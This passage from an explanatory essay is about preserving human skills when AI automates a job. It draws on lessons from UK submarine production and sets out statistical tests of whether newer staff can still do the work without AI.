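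The group would have needed real work, though. RAND thought that upgrades, concept studies and unmanned craft would help maintain the designers' skills but would not be enough, even together. It also estimated that a steady flow of orders could make each boat 5 to 10 per cent cheaper to build.

Nearly twenty years separated the design of the Vanguard class from that of Astute, about the same as the interval between rebuildings of the shrine at Ise. But the people at the shrine know when the next rebuilding will come and spend years preparing for it, and the carpenters repeat a known design. The shipyard at Barrow had no firm date to keep people on for, and then had to build something new with unfamiliar software.

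Restarting has not solved the problem. Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that by February 2026 only five of the seven Astutes had left the yard and the programme had cost more than £12 billion. Scott lists lost skills, inconsistent policy and a weakened supply base among the causes. A 2024 fire has also made the last boat's delivery date uncertain. The government now wants a new submarine every 18 months, but an analyst told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was unclear whether the money could deliver the necessary skills. A critic quoted by Nuclear Engineering International blames the current delays on a "catastrophic failure of succession and leadership planning".

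### A test of survival

Whichever method an organisation chooses, it needs to find out whether the skill has reached the next generation. The most direct way is to have people who started work after the automation was introduced do the whole task without it and without help from veterans, to a standard set beforehand.

The port could give its newest planners the details of ships that called last March and have them plan the loading by hand. Because those ships have already sailed, a bad plan would harm nobody. The port would set the pass criteria before the test. A plan would have to be safe, be ready before the ship would have berthed, and take no more than 20 per cent longer to carry out than the AI's plan did. The planners could use printed manuals, which would survive the loss of the AI, but not an AI search tool. In a live exercise, a veteran could step in to stop a dangerous mistake,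 but the planner would then fail that attempt.

A test of whether a skill survives has to cover the whole task because small weaknesses compound. If a job has five stages and people succeed at each 95 per cent of the time, they will complete the job only about 77 per cent of the time.

Suppose 20 planners take the test and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect result therefore still allows a true failure rate of about 14 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives nearly the same answer. Larger tests can rule out lower failure rates, but they also make it harder for a good programme to get a perfect score:

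| People tested, all passing | Highest failure rate the result still allows | Chance of a perfect score if the true failure rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

One failure among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22 per cent. An organisation would have to test 93 people to show a failure rate below 5 per cent while allowing for one failure.

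Whether a 14 per cent failure rate is acceptable depends on the work. It would be far too high for landing an airliner, but it may be fine for a tax report that a colleague can check the next day. Two planners working separately would both fail only about 2 per cent of the time, provided they did not fail for the same reason.

The calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent and that the people are typical. If they all had the same gifted teacher or faced the same fault, the result is weak evidence about other teachers and faults. One planner passing 20 times shows only that one planner can do it. Something as large as a submarine may be attempted only once in a decade, and a single success proves little, as the first row of the table shows. The builders then have to rely on tests of the separate stages.

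The full test is not yet possible in many occupations, because nearly all their qualified workers trained before AI. For now, the most recent recruits can be tested. A stricter version would have those who pass teach the next group, again without veterans, because people can learn a skill well enough to use it but not to teach it.

### Signs that a programme exists only on paper

Some warning signs are visible without a formal test:

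- Managers announce every drill in advance. Curtis LeMay, who built up America's nuclear bomber force after the Second World War, reputedly arrived at bases without warning, ordered the bombers into the air and dismissed commanders whose crews were too slow. A planned drill can still teach people a lot, but it doesn't show how ready they are on an ordinary day.
- The same few experts do the manual work each time. The drill then shows that those experts still have the skill, and they may all retire within a few years of one another.
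- Nobody has made anything from the documents.
- The reports count activity instead of ability. Los Alamos has recorded its 100 videos and put 4,000 people through an introductory course on nuclear weapons, but neither figure shows what anyone can do. Its one-to-one glovebox assessments are better evidence.
- Nobody ever fails. Either the standard is too low or someone is quietly helping.

### What organisations have tried with AI

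There is still little evidence on how well these methods work for jobs that depend on AI. Most of the research from 2025 and 2026 measures skill loss rather than testing remedies. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial comes closest to testing a period of work without AI, and its experienced doctors showed no significant decline, but it did not compare different amounts of unaided practice.

Cho and colleagues' AI-written guides helped novice tutors, and the hint-giving tutor did not harm Turkish pupils in 2023. But neither study followed people long enough to show whether they kept the skill.

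Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose that organisations hold yearly reviews of the jobs they keep for people and gradually record what staff know where AI assists them. They have no results from either yet.

A large bank or hospital group could run a more useful trial fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign recruits to work without AI one day a week or to use it every day, then test both groups without AI after a year. If 80 per cent of the weekly practice group passed, compared with 60 per cent of the others, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The organisation could then weigh the value of the extra skill against the cost of the slower days.
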